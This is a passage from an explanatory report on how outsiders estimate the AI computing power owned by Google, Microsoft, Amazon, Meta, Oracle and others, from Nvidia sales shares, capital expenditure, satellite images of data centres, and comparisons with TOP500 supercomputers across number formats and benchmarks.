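With *h* at 50%, the factor is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount, so Microsoft, with 21% of the revenue, would get about 22% of the chips. Epoch AI also leaves out the chip versions made for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy.

### Checking the shares against capital expenditure

Hyperscalers publish their capital expenditure but don't say how much of it goes to Nvidia. An estimator who assigns a company a share of Nvidia's sales can still check whether that amount is a plausible fraction of the company's capital expenditure.

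Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $190 billion in the year to January 2026. A 21% share for Microsoft would be $40 billion, or 36% of its capital expenditure of about $110 billion. Meta's capital expenditure was $72 billion. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of this revenue, it would have paid Nvidia $21 billion, or 29% of its capital expenditure, slightly less than the 30% or so that Epoch AI calculates for 2024. That percentage seems unlikely to have fallen in a year when Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share of the revenue to 13%, which brings the percentage to 34%.

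Epoch AI used Meta's spending to choose 13%, so it can't also count that spending as confirmation. It made a separate calculation, starting from total spending and estimating how much would go to chips. That gave Microsoft about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta about 11%. Epoch AI considers both results consistent with its shares, given the uncertainty, but the 11% result doesn't support raising Meta's share.

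The check works best for Microsoft and Meta because Nvidia supplies most of their AI chips. Google's budget also covers TPUs and the data centres around them. Google spent about $18 billion more than Meta in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks its TPU programme cost considerably more than that. Google could therefore have bought less from Nvidia than Meta did, but its budget doesn't show how much less. The check is even harder to apply to Amazon, whose budget also covers warehouses for its retail business.

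Oracle's capital expenditure, by contrast, understates its share of Nvidia's sales. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, half of what Meta spent. But Oracle leases its buildings, and it told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending went on equipment. Its Nvidia purchases were therefore probably more than half of Meta's, and Epoch AI raised Oracle's estimated share from the 6% implied by spending alone to 7 or 8%.

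Amazon spends the most of these companies but ranks third in computing power. Google ranks first, despite spending less than Amazon or Microsoft, mainly because TPUs give it more speed per dollar.

People misread Google's spending long before the company bought AI chips in bulk. In an online argument in about 2014, one participant thought Google might control a very large part of the world's computing, and cited the $7 billion it had spent in 2013. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 had cost $390 million. At that price, $7 billion would buy 18 Tianhe-2s, with a combined speed of about 610 petaFLOP/s, six times Naik's guess for Google's entire fleet.

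Another participant objected that the $7 billion was all of Google's capital expenditure, including land, buildings and its home broadband network, and that chips were a small part of a data centre's cost. This was correct, but the participant also compared Google with the revenue of the whole semiconductor industry, much of which comes from memory and phone chips. Google's electricity use and existing server counts were more useful, and suggested that Google had 2 to 3% of the world's servers.

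### The largest fleets at the end of 2025

Epoch AI calculates a company's total by adding the company's Nvidia chips to any TPUs, Amazon Trainium chips or AMD accelerators it owns. It puts Google first, with around 5 million H100 equivalents. An article on longform.social gives Epoch AI's totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives Meta's total and a world total of about 20 million.

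| Company | H100e | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% | TPUs, with about a quarter from Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia, with some AMD |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12–13% | Nvidia and Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11–12% | Nvidia and AMD |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |

Google's 5 million H100e have a theoretical peak of about 10 zettaFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. The totals for Meta and Microsoft are slightly too low because Epoch AI leaves out the AI chips that those two companies design themselves. Both make far fewer of their own chips than Google or Amazon.

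These figures are for chips sold, many of which were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, including 4 million of Google's. If it takes six months, the world figure falls to 12 million. The ranking should stay the same unless some companies install their chips much faster than others.

Epoch AI has already corrected its world total, which counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because they had not been subtracted from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data puts the error at around 1 million H100e, or 5% of the total. Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds. The increase to 71% is probably due mostly to the correction, which reduced the world total but not the companies' own fleets.

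A company's fleet is much easier to estimate when the company discloses more. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and probably owns the most Nvidia chips after the hyperscalers, told investors that it had 250,000 of them and 360 MW of power capacity at the end of 2024. It then reported its power capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of only 811,000 to 866,000.

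Estimators can also check their estimate of CoreWeave's fleet against the company's revenue. At typical rental prices and with 80% of the chips in use, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. Estimators can't do this for Microsoft or Google, which use many of their chips themselves and don't report what they earn from renting out the rest.

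### When intervals overlap

Epoch AI gives a range for each company, and the ranges can overlap even when the companies' ranking is fairly certain. Its *FAQ* attributes this to a source of error that the estimates share. If Nvidia sold more chips than the model's figure, all its large customers probably own more than their median estimates.

Suppose that Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, that company A bought 20 to 22% of them, and that company B bought 15 to 17%. (The numbers are invented.) A then owns between 2.0 and 3.1 million, and B between 1.5 and 2.4 million. These ranges overlap, but A owns more than B whatever Nvidia's total is, because A's share is larger. For example, B could not have 2.3 million while A has 2.1 million, because B's figure would require Nvidia's total to be near the top of its range and A's would require it to be near the bottom.

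This applies well to Microsoft and Meta, which depend mainly on Nvidia. It applies less well to Google and Microsoft, because most of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, so an error in Nvidia's total would change Microsoft's fleet much more than Google's. Google still looks likely to be ahead, because even if its TPUs provided only 3.1 million H100e, the bottom of their interval, the count of Nvidia chips would have to be at least 30% too low for Microsoft to match it.

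Amazon's lead over Meta is much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle's 7 to 8% of Nvidia's sales brought it just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Each percentage point thus represented nearly 70,000 H100e, and perhaps 90,000 over the whole year. Amazon is only about 200,000 H100e ahead of Meta, so moving between one and two percentage points of Nvidia's 2025 sales from Amazon to Meta would reverse their order. Nvidia's remarks also roughly fix the group's total, so overestimating one company's share usually means underestimating another's.

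### What changed since the 2024 estimates

Epoch AI made a simpler estimate in 2024. It started with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from early 2022 to mid-2024, about $111 billion, and subtracted networking equipment, which left roughly $90 billion. It treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100, at $20,000 to $40,000 each. The result was the equivalent of about 3 million H100s. It put Microsoft's share at 12 to 25%.

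Voronoi, a data graphics site, published the resulting totals of 1.24 million H100e for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon. It described 320,000 of Google's as TPUs, which must be a mistake. The other 920,000 would then be Nvidia chips, almost a third of everything Nvidia had sold, but Epoch AI estimated Google's share at 5 to 12%. Voronoi probably swapped the two figures. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reported that Google's TPUs alone were worth at least 600,000 H100s.

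An estimate posted online late in 2024 started from Meta's stated target of the equivalent of 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. The author assumed that Meta would reach this target and scaled it by the companies' shares of Nvidia's revenue to get 750,000 to 900,000 for Microsoft. This avoids estimating Nvidia's prices and total sales, but any error in Meta's figure carries over to Microsoft's. For Google, the author assumed that TPUs accounted for two-thirds of its spending on AI chips and arrived at 1 to 1.5 million.

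Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, Epoch AI's total for Google quadrupled, Microsoft's grew about fivefold, and Amazon's grew more than eightfold. Some of Amazon's increase comes from adding Trainium chips, which the 2024 estimate left out. Epoch AI also compared chips by their 16-bit speed in 2024, but now uses 8-bit speed where it can. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while a TPU v4 is no faster, so a TPU v4 now counts as about 0.14 H100e instead of 0.28. This change somewhat understates Google's growth.

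The totals for the end of 2025 are also quickly going out of date. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its comparison of the hyperscalers because the data were not final. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. Chip makers sold around 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at that rate, they sold another 19 million in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly as many as in all previous years combined. A company that kept its share of the world total would then have almost doubled its fleet between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026.

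## Counting from satellite images, permits and building records

A supplier's revenue can show how many chips a company bought, but not where they are or whether they are running. Another approach is to find the buildings. A large AI data centre can draw as much power as a city and usually needs cooling equipment too big to hide, so outsiders can estimate its computing power from overhead images. This works well for some individual sites, but estimating a company's whole fleet from the known sites is much harder.

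### Finding a site and dating its buildings

Epoch AI keeps a public database of such estimates. It finds sites through company announcements, news stories and social media, and sometimes by accident. While searching for a Meta data centre, its researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and identified the site by its buildings, which resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

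From above, a data centre looks like a warehouse, usually with rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators and an electrical substation. The diesel generators pollute the air, so the builder normally needs an air quality permit, which lists their number and capacity. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, in which case the permit shows roughly how much power the site can use. But some install much less, especially at the largest sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

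Satellite images then show when each building went up. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and, though coarse, show cleared land and new roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show the fans on each cooling unit.

Images don't show the day a building starts operating, so Epoch AI uses a rule of thumb that this happens about five months after the roof is finished. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* applies this rule to a site in Indiana where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic. It counts buildings 1 to 7 as operational from 23 June 2025. It adds buildings 8 to 11 on 23 December, because their roofs had been complete for more than seven months and their generators looked finished.

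### From cooling fans to chips

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment indicates how much power they can use. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that it could predict a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and size of its fans. The next steps are:

*IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

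*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

IT power is the most that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of the facility's total power capacity to its IT power capacity. It is slightly higher than the usual PUE, which is based on energy use over a year, because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better evidence.

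One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2 the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

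The last step converts power to chips:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

The two overheads allow for the rest of the server and the network equipment, as in Epoch AI's company-wide estimates. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for chips not made by Nvidia, so a 960 W TPU v7 needs about 1,670 W. If the Omaha building held only v7 chips, it would have 105,000 to 126,000 of them, or 245,000 to 294,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's average rate for TPUs since the v5, it would have 177,000 to 212,000 H100e. The choice of chip affects the estimate more than the remaining uncertainty about power.

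Epoch AI usually has to guess which chips a data centre contains. It assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying a quarter earlier, according to Epoch AI's estimates of chip ownership. It excludes ownership estimates that are themselves based on data centres, to avoid circular reasoning. If a company discloses the number and type of chips, Epoch AI can calculate power from the chips instead of the reverse, which it considers more trustworthy.

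### How far off a site estimate can be

Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the unit. In practice, Epoch AI's errors have been smaller. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases it had a reference value, such as a power figure calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These comparisons probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it to fit the reference data.

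It expects larger errors for new sites. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Epoch AI's usual 80% interval for a data centre is a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

Using several sources for the same site can reduce the error. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

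### Project Rainier: from two sites to a whole fleet

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres that run Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. Epoch AI used two of the project's sites, New Carlisle and Madison, to estimate how many Trainium2 chips Amazon had in total at the end of 2025.

Counting fans doesn't work at these sites because Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI relied on construction dates, regulatory filings and remarks by Amazon. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considered this a good fit for the seven buildings it had already marked as operational, which by its own figures held about 65,000 chips each, or about 455,000 in total.

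The estimate of 714,000 chips for New Carlisle at the end of December comes from counting eleven buildings at 65,000 chips each. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* counts five buildings in Mississippi, which held about 320,000 chips. The computing power per building is the same at both sites, so if 65,000 is too high or too low, both totals are too.

The two sites together had about 1.03 million chips. To get from there to all of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI divided by two shares:

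*chips at the two sites ÷ Rainier's share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 = total Trainium2*

Rainier's estimated share of Anthropic's chips is 70 to 85%. The upper end is based on SemiAnalysis figures, which suggest that about 15% of Anthropic's Trainium capacity predated the two sites. Epoch AI put Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips at 60 to 90%, which it calls a rough guess.

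The table shows the total for different shares, always starting from the same 1.03 million chips.

| Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic has 60% of all Trainium2 | Anthropic has 75% | Anthropic has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 million | 2.0 million | 1.6 million |
| 77.5% | 2.2 million | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 85% | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | 1.4 million |

Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the number of chips at each site, gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The 1.9 million estimate is slightly above the 1.8 million in the middle of the table, probably because a few very high results raise the average.

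### The 1.4 million chips that "landed"

In early January 2026, Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million chips, 79% more than the 1.4 million that Amazon (2026) reported on 5 February as "landed". The documented model's estimate of 1.9 million is 36% above Amazon's figure, which is near the bottom of the model's interval.

If Epoch AI counted the chips at the two sites correctly, those sites held 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million chips, compared with 41% of the estimated 2.5 million. The whole surplus of 1.1 million then came from the scaling step and consisted of chips that Epoch AI had not located at either site. The documented ranges barely allow a share of 74%, which requires about 85% for Rainier and 87% for Anthropic.

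But the site count may also have been too high. In February, Amazon announced that Project Rainier had "500,000+" chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure for the two sites. Amazon's number may have been out of date, because it had already reported "nearly 500,000" in October. The four New Carlisle buildings that Epoch AI added on 23 December may also not yet have had all their chips. Without those buildings, the two sites had about 775,000 chips, and the middle values of both shares give a total of 1.3 million, very close to Amazon's.

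The number of chips per building is also uncertain. Data Centre Magazine's *AWS* describes the nearly 500,000 chips as spread across data centres in the United States, but the head of AWS had said that about 500,000 were in Indiana alone. Semafor also reports a Pennsylvania location, which Epoch AI left out of its calculation. If the 500,000 covered several states, each building in Indiana held fewer than 65,000 chips. Amazon's total shows that the final estimate was too high, but not which input was wrong.

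It also depends on what "landed" means. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the call with investors, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. He could have meant chips delivered or chips in operation, and the figure was probably for early February, not the end of December.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 650,000 Trainium2 chips in the second half of 2025, or about 3,500 a day. If "landed" means that 1.4 million chips had been delivered by 5 February, Amazon had about 1.27 million at the end of December. If it means they were operational, and installation takes three months, the 1.4 million had arrived by early November and Amazon had about 1.6 million by the end of December. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its central estimate because one correction lowers the count and the other raises it, and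 it suggests an error of perhaps 10%. If the count was 1.6 million, the documented model would be only 19% too high, but 2.5 million is wrong on either reading.

### Colossus 1, where the owner described the chips

The method works much better when one company owns everything on the site and discloses what is inside. Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Musk published a breakdown of its chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* counts 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, and a B200 in this configuration is about 2.5 times as fast, so the total is 276,000 H100e. Epoch AI puts the IT power at 340 MW.

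In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site and announced that the site had more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's count of 230,000 fits this well. But the match mainly supports Musk's figures, because Epoch AI did not get its chip figures from images. From 340 MW alone, an estimator could have justified any figure from 234,000 H100e, if all the chips were H100s, to 412,000 H100e, if they were all GB200s.

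The images were more useful for following changes. In September 2025 they showed that xAI had removed some of its chillers and was adding cooling towers, but had apparently not yet connected a new substation. Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 209,000 H100e until November. xAI presumably still owned all the chips but may have been unable to run a quarter of them, which purchase records could not have shown.

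Epoch AI uses its data on individual sites to estimate xAI's entire fleet. It doesn't do this for the hyperscalers, whose chips are spread over many more sites.

### What satellite images miss

Satellite images of a building don't show which chips are inside. In November 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The power figure hardly changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Epoch AI had assumed that the site contained only Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, but it now thinks there are several types, including more than 80,000 of the H20s that Nvidia made for China.

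Images don't show who owns or uses the chips either. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run its work on them, so an estimator can easily assign rented space to the wrong fleet. Epoch AI names a chip owner for 86 of its 96 sites and a user for 71, and marks some of these as speculative, including Anthropic's use of Madison. When Anthropic took over the computing at Colossus 1, the next satellite image showed no major changes. Where several companies share a site, outsiders often don't know how much each one uses.

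A finished building can also stand partly empty until its servers are installed. The database records capacity, but Epoch AI notes that average power consumption is typically only 60 to 80% of it, because of idle time and maintenance. Forecasts are even less reliable. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) forecast that Stargate Abilene would reach 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, but Epoch AI's later records imply that it did so around the start of November.

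Analysts can disagree about the same buildings. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell why the rankings differ.

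Small sites are easy to miss, and Epoch AI warns that those below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Amazon's plain buildings are also easy to miss, because each can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling equipment. In *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 鲍 (2026) quotes Jassy as saying in October 2026 that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. At that pace, it would install 65,000 chips, as many as Epoch AI assumes for one Rainier building, every ten or eleven days. Epoch AI's records show only eleven new buildings in the first ten months of 2026 at New Carlisle, Madison and a third probable Rainier site, described in Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland*. Unless Amazon reached that pace only recently, most of its new chips must have gone elsewhere.

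### How much of the world's AI computing power is on the map

Coverage has improved quickly. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) was built from public reports and covered an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Epoch AI's satellite-based database launched that November with 13 American sites totalling 2.5 million H100e, which Epoch AI put at about 15% of the world total. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing power in operation, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

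The interval is wide because both the total for the sites and the total for the world are uncertain. Epoch AI bases the world total on chip sales, so adding up the sites does not independently check it. More than half of the world's AI computing power is probably still missing from the database, and coverage of a single company can be higher or lower than the average. The largest Google site that Epoch AI lists, Pryor (North), has 637,000 H100e, about an eighth of the 5 million that Google owned at the end of 2025, as estimated from chip sales.

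## Number formats and benchmarks: how the ratio to a supercomputer changes

The estimate of 5 million H100e for Google's fleet at the end of 2025 is based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, while Linpack measures sustained speed with 64-bit numbers. A fair comparison uses the same number format for both machines, and either peak or sustained speed for both. Depending on the measures used, Google's fleet is estimated to be more than 5,000 times, about 110 times or roughly ten times as fast as El Capitan, the leading American supercomputer.

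### The leading supercomputers in November 2026

According to TOP500 (2026), the ten fastest machines on the November 2026 list were the same as in June, and only 27 of the 500 were new, the fewest ever. This table combines Linpack scores and peak speeds from TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) with results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). All speeds are in petaFLOP/s.

| Rank | Machine | Linpack | 64-bit peak | Linpack as share of peak | HPCG |
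|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 2,736 | 80% | 22.00 |
| 2 | El Capitan (US) | 1,809 | 2,821 | 64% | 17.41 |
| 3 | Frontier (US) | 1,353 | 2,056 | 66% | 14.05 |
| 4 | Aurora (US) | 1,012 | 1,980 | 51% | 5.61 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1,000 | 1,226 | 82% | No result |
| 7 | Eagle (Microsoft, US) | 561 | 847 | 66% | Not given |
| 9 | Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 537 | 82% | 16.00 |

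LineShine beats El Capitan by more than 20% on Linpack, although El Capitan has the higher peak performance. The TOP500 list may leave out faster machines, because operators choose whether to submit results. 蔺 reports that China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163.

Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the TOP500's top ten that belongs to a hyperscaler. TOP500 counts each of an H100's 132 processing blocks as a core, so Eagle's 2,073,600 cores exactly fit 1,800 servers, each with 96 CPU cores and eight H100s. Those servers would have 14,400 H100s in total, equal to about 0.4% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Microsoft owned at the end of 2025.

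Eagle's Linpack score, measured in 64-bit arithmetic, works out to 39 teraFLOP/s per H100, about a fiftieth of the chip's 8-bit peak.

### From 5,500 to 1 down to 113 to 1

Google's 8-bit peak is about 9.9 × 10^21 operations per second, almost 5,500 times El Capitan's Linpack score of 1.809 × 10^18. Both numbers are reasonable, but the ratio doesn't show how much faster any one program would run on Google's fleet than on El Capitan.

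El Capitan's chips can do 8-bit arithmetic too. Timothy Prickett Morgan of the computing news site The Next Platform, quoted at length in Griffin (2025), *Google claims Ironwood chip is 24x faster than the world’s fastest supercomputer*, counts 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators in the machine, with a combined 8-bit peak of 87.36 exaFLOP/s. Each MI300A therefore has a peak of 1.96 petaFLOP/s, or 0.99 H100e, and El Capitan has about 44,100 H100e. Google's 5 million H100e are 113 times as many. If only 4 million were running, the ratio was 91.

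The larger ratio is the product of three numbers:

*113 × 31 × 1.56 ≈ 5,500*

The 31 is El Capitan's 8-bit peak divided by its 64-bit peak, and the 1.56 is its 64-bit peak divided by its Linpack score, so neither depends on Google's fleet.

Electricity use gives a rough check on these ratios. TOP500 lists El Capitan's power as 29.7 MW, while Google's computing equipment averaged about 4.4 GW in 2025, or 148 times as much. Some of Google's electricity went to storage and ordinary servers, so a ratio of 113 in AI computing power is believable. A ratio of 5,500 would require Google's equipment to have done 37 times as much computing per watt as El Capitan.

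### Google's claim about the Ironwood pod

Google itself compared an 8-bit peak with a 64-bit Linpack score in April 2025, when it announced Ironwood, the TPU v7. It sells these chips in pods of up to 9,216, linked by a dedicated network. According to the announcement, as copied by lennxa in *Ironwood*, a full pod has a peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s, "more than 24x the compute power" of El Capitan, which Google described as having "just 1.7 Exaflops per pod". The 1.7 exaFLOP/s was the score for the whole of El Capitan, which isn't divided into pods.

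The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Each chip has a peak of 4,614 teraFLOP/s, according to Mujtaba (2025), in *Google Provides Detailed Insight on Next-Gen “Ironwood” TPU Superpod*, and 9,216 of them make 42.5 exaFLOP/s. El Capitan's Linpack score was then 1.742 exaFLOP/s, and 42.5 ÷ 1.742 is 24.4. (The score of 1.809 dates from a later run, reported in TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System* (2025).)

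On 17 April 2025, a week after Google's conference, Prickett Morgan called Google's comparison of the pod with El Capitan "perfectly silly" (The Next Platform, *Ironwood*). Google had compared the pod's theoretical peak speed on short numbers with El Capitan's sustained speed on long ones. At peak 8-bit speed, El Capitan reaches 87.36 exaFLOP/s and the pod 42.52. El Capitan is thus 2.05 times as fast, and Google's ratio was too high by a factor of 50.

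Google's customers may not need 64-bit arithmetic, which would be a good reason to ignore El Capitan's Linpack score, but not to compare it with the pod's 8-bit peak. The pod does have an advantage in energy efficiency. Google's announcement put its power at nearly 10 MW, a third of El Capitan's, so it has about 45% more 8-bit speed per megawatt.

Prickett Morgan also argued that El Capitan was the better value, but this part of his case is weaker because it depends on his estimate of the pod's cost. He estimated that the pod cost $445 million to build and El Capitan $600 million, or $21 and $14 per teraFLOP/s of 16-bit speed, respectively. His pod estimate works out to $48,000 per chip, whereas Patel and colleagues later valued the same chips in finished racks at about $25,000 each. At that price, a pod would cost about $230 million, or about $11 per teraFLOP/s, which is less than El Capitan.

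### The ratio at 64 bits

Much of Google's fleet is poorly suited to scientific simulations that need 64-bit arithmetic throughout. TPUs provide about three-quarters of the fleet's H100e but have no 64-bit arithmetic circuits.

Nvidia's AI chips vary widely in 64-bit speed. TOP500's peak for Eagle comes to 59 teraFLOP/s per H100, including a small contribution from the CPUs. Nvidia rates the B200 at only about 40 teraFLOP/s, although it is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 on 8-bit numbers. The B300 reaches little more than 1 teraFLOP/s, because Nvidia removed most of its 64-bit circuits to fit more low-precision ones. Replacing older chips with newer AI chips can therefore reduce a fleet's 64-bit speed while greatly increasing its H100e.

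Google's 64-bit total depends on which Nvidia chips it has. If it bought 8% of the 4 million Hoppers that Jensen Huang counted, it has 320,000, with a combined 64-bit peak of 19 exaFLOP/s. The rest of its Nvidia computing power, about 930,000 H100e, would come from about 370,000 Blackwells. These would add 15 exaFLOP/s if they are all B200s, but only about 0.5 if they are all B300s.

Ordinary servers, which counts in H100e leave out, matter again at 64 bits. Google doesn't publish their number or their processors, so consider a hypothetical million servers. Each has two 64-core CPUs that run at 2.5 GHz and perform 16 operations per core per tick:

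*128 cores × 2.5 billion ticks × 16 operations ≈ 5 teraFLOP/s per server*

A million such servers have a peak of 5 exaFLOP/s, 1.8 times El Capitan's. Three million servers, roughly the number Google's electricity use would have supported a decade ago, have a peak of 15 exaFLOP/s.

| What the ratio compares | Google, exaFLOP/s | El Capitan, exaFLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit peak with 64-bit Linpack | 9,900 | 1.8 | 5,500 |
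| 8-bit peak with 8-bit peak | 9,900 | 87 | 113 |
| 64-bit peak with 64-bit peak, Nvidia chips and a million servers | 24–39 | 2.8 | 9–14 |
| 64-bit peak with 64-bit peak, a million servers alone | 5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The last two rows are much less certain than the second because they depend on a guessed mix of chips and an invented number of servers. They still show that Google's lead at 64 bits is probably about a tenth of its lead at 8 bits.

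A different kind of CPU could change the result considerably. LineShine has no accelerators. *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026) lists a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraFLOP/s for LineShine's 304-core LX2 processor, slightly more than that of an H100 in Eagle. Each LX2 core performs 128 operations per clock tick, eight times as many as a core in the hypothetical server. The million ordinary servers would have less than twice the combined peak of LineShine's 45,360 processors.

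### Building 64-bit arithmetic out of 8-bit arithmetic

Software can partly make up for missing 64-bit circuits. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, and Nvidia includes a version in its linear-algebra library.

The method works like long multiplication. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant binary digits. The program splits each number into eight pieces of seven digits, multiplies the pieces on the chip's 8-bit circuits, and adds the results at the right positions. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of the other would take 64 multiplications, but 28 of these affect only digits too small to matter, so 36 are enough.

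A chip with the H100's 8-bit speed can therefore emulate 64-bit arithmetic at no more than 1,979 ÷ 36, or 55 teraFLOP/s. The H100 gains nothing, since its own 64-bit circuits are as fast, but a TPU, which has no 64-bit hardware, would reach a useful speed. If all of Google's 5 million H100e could run the scheme at this limit, they would reach 275 exaFLOP/s. That is 97 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak, close to the 113 to 1 ratio for 8-bit arithmetic.

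Google couldn't reach this limit in practice. Splitting the numbers into pieces and adding the results takes time, and numbers of very different sizes need more pieces. The limit also assumes that the chips reach their rated speed on 8-bit whole numbers. Ironwood's rating is for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which keep at most four significant binary digits, so each 64-bit number would need many more pieces. And the scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in Linpack but not in many scientific programs.

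### Why Linpack comes close to peak and HPCG doesn't

A chip reaches its peak speed only if numbers arrive from memory as fast as it can use them. Linpack makes this easy because it spends most of its time multiplying blocks of a matrix. Multiplying two blocks of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers takes 2 billion operations on 2 million numbers, so the chip can use each number a thousand times after fetching it once.

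HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, solves a system of equations in which almost all the coefficients are zero. Simulations of heat or fluids produce systems like this, because each point interacts only with its neighbours. The program skips the zeros. For each remaining coefficient, the chip typically fetches 12 bytes (8 for the number and 4 for its position), then does one multiplication and one addition.

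An MI300A can read 5.3 terabytes per second from memory. HPCG needs 12 bytes for every two operations, which limits the chip to 0.88 teraFLOP/s, about 1.4% of its 64-bit peak, so faster arithmetic circuits would hardly help. El Capitan's actual HPCG score is 0.39 teraFLOP/s per chip, or 0.6% of peak. Communication between chips causes some of the remaining loss.

The choice of benchmark can greatly change how supercomputers rank. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, has a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but 92% of its HPCG speed, because its processors have much faster memory relative to their arithmetic speed.

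Nobody has published an HPCG result for Google's fleet, but 113 to 1 would probably overstate the fleet's lead on this kind of work. The TPU v6e, which provides most of the fleet's TPU computing power, has 94% of the MI300A's 8-bit speed but reads memory at about 1.6 terabytes per second, less than a third of the MI300A's rate.

### Tests that mix number formats

HPL-MxP, the Linpack-like test that allows shorter numbers, is the closest thing to a common test for supercomputers and AI chips. The program finds an approximate solution in short numbers, calculates the remaining error in 64-bit arithmetic, and uses the error to improve the solution. It repeats the last two steps until the answer is accurate enough.

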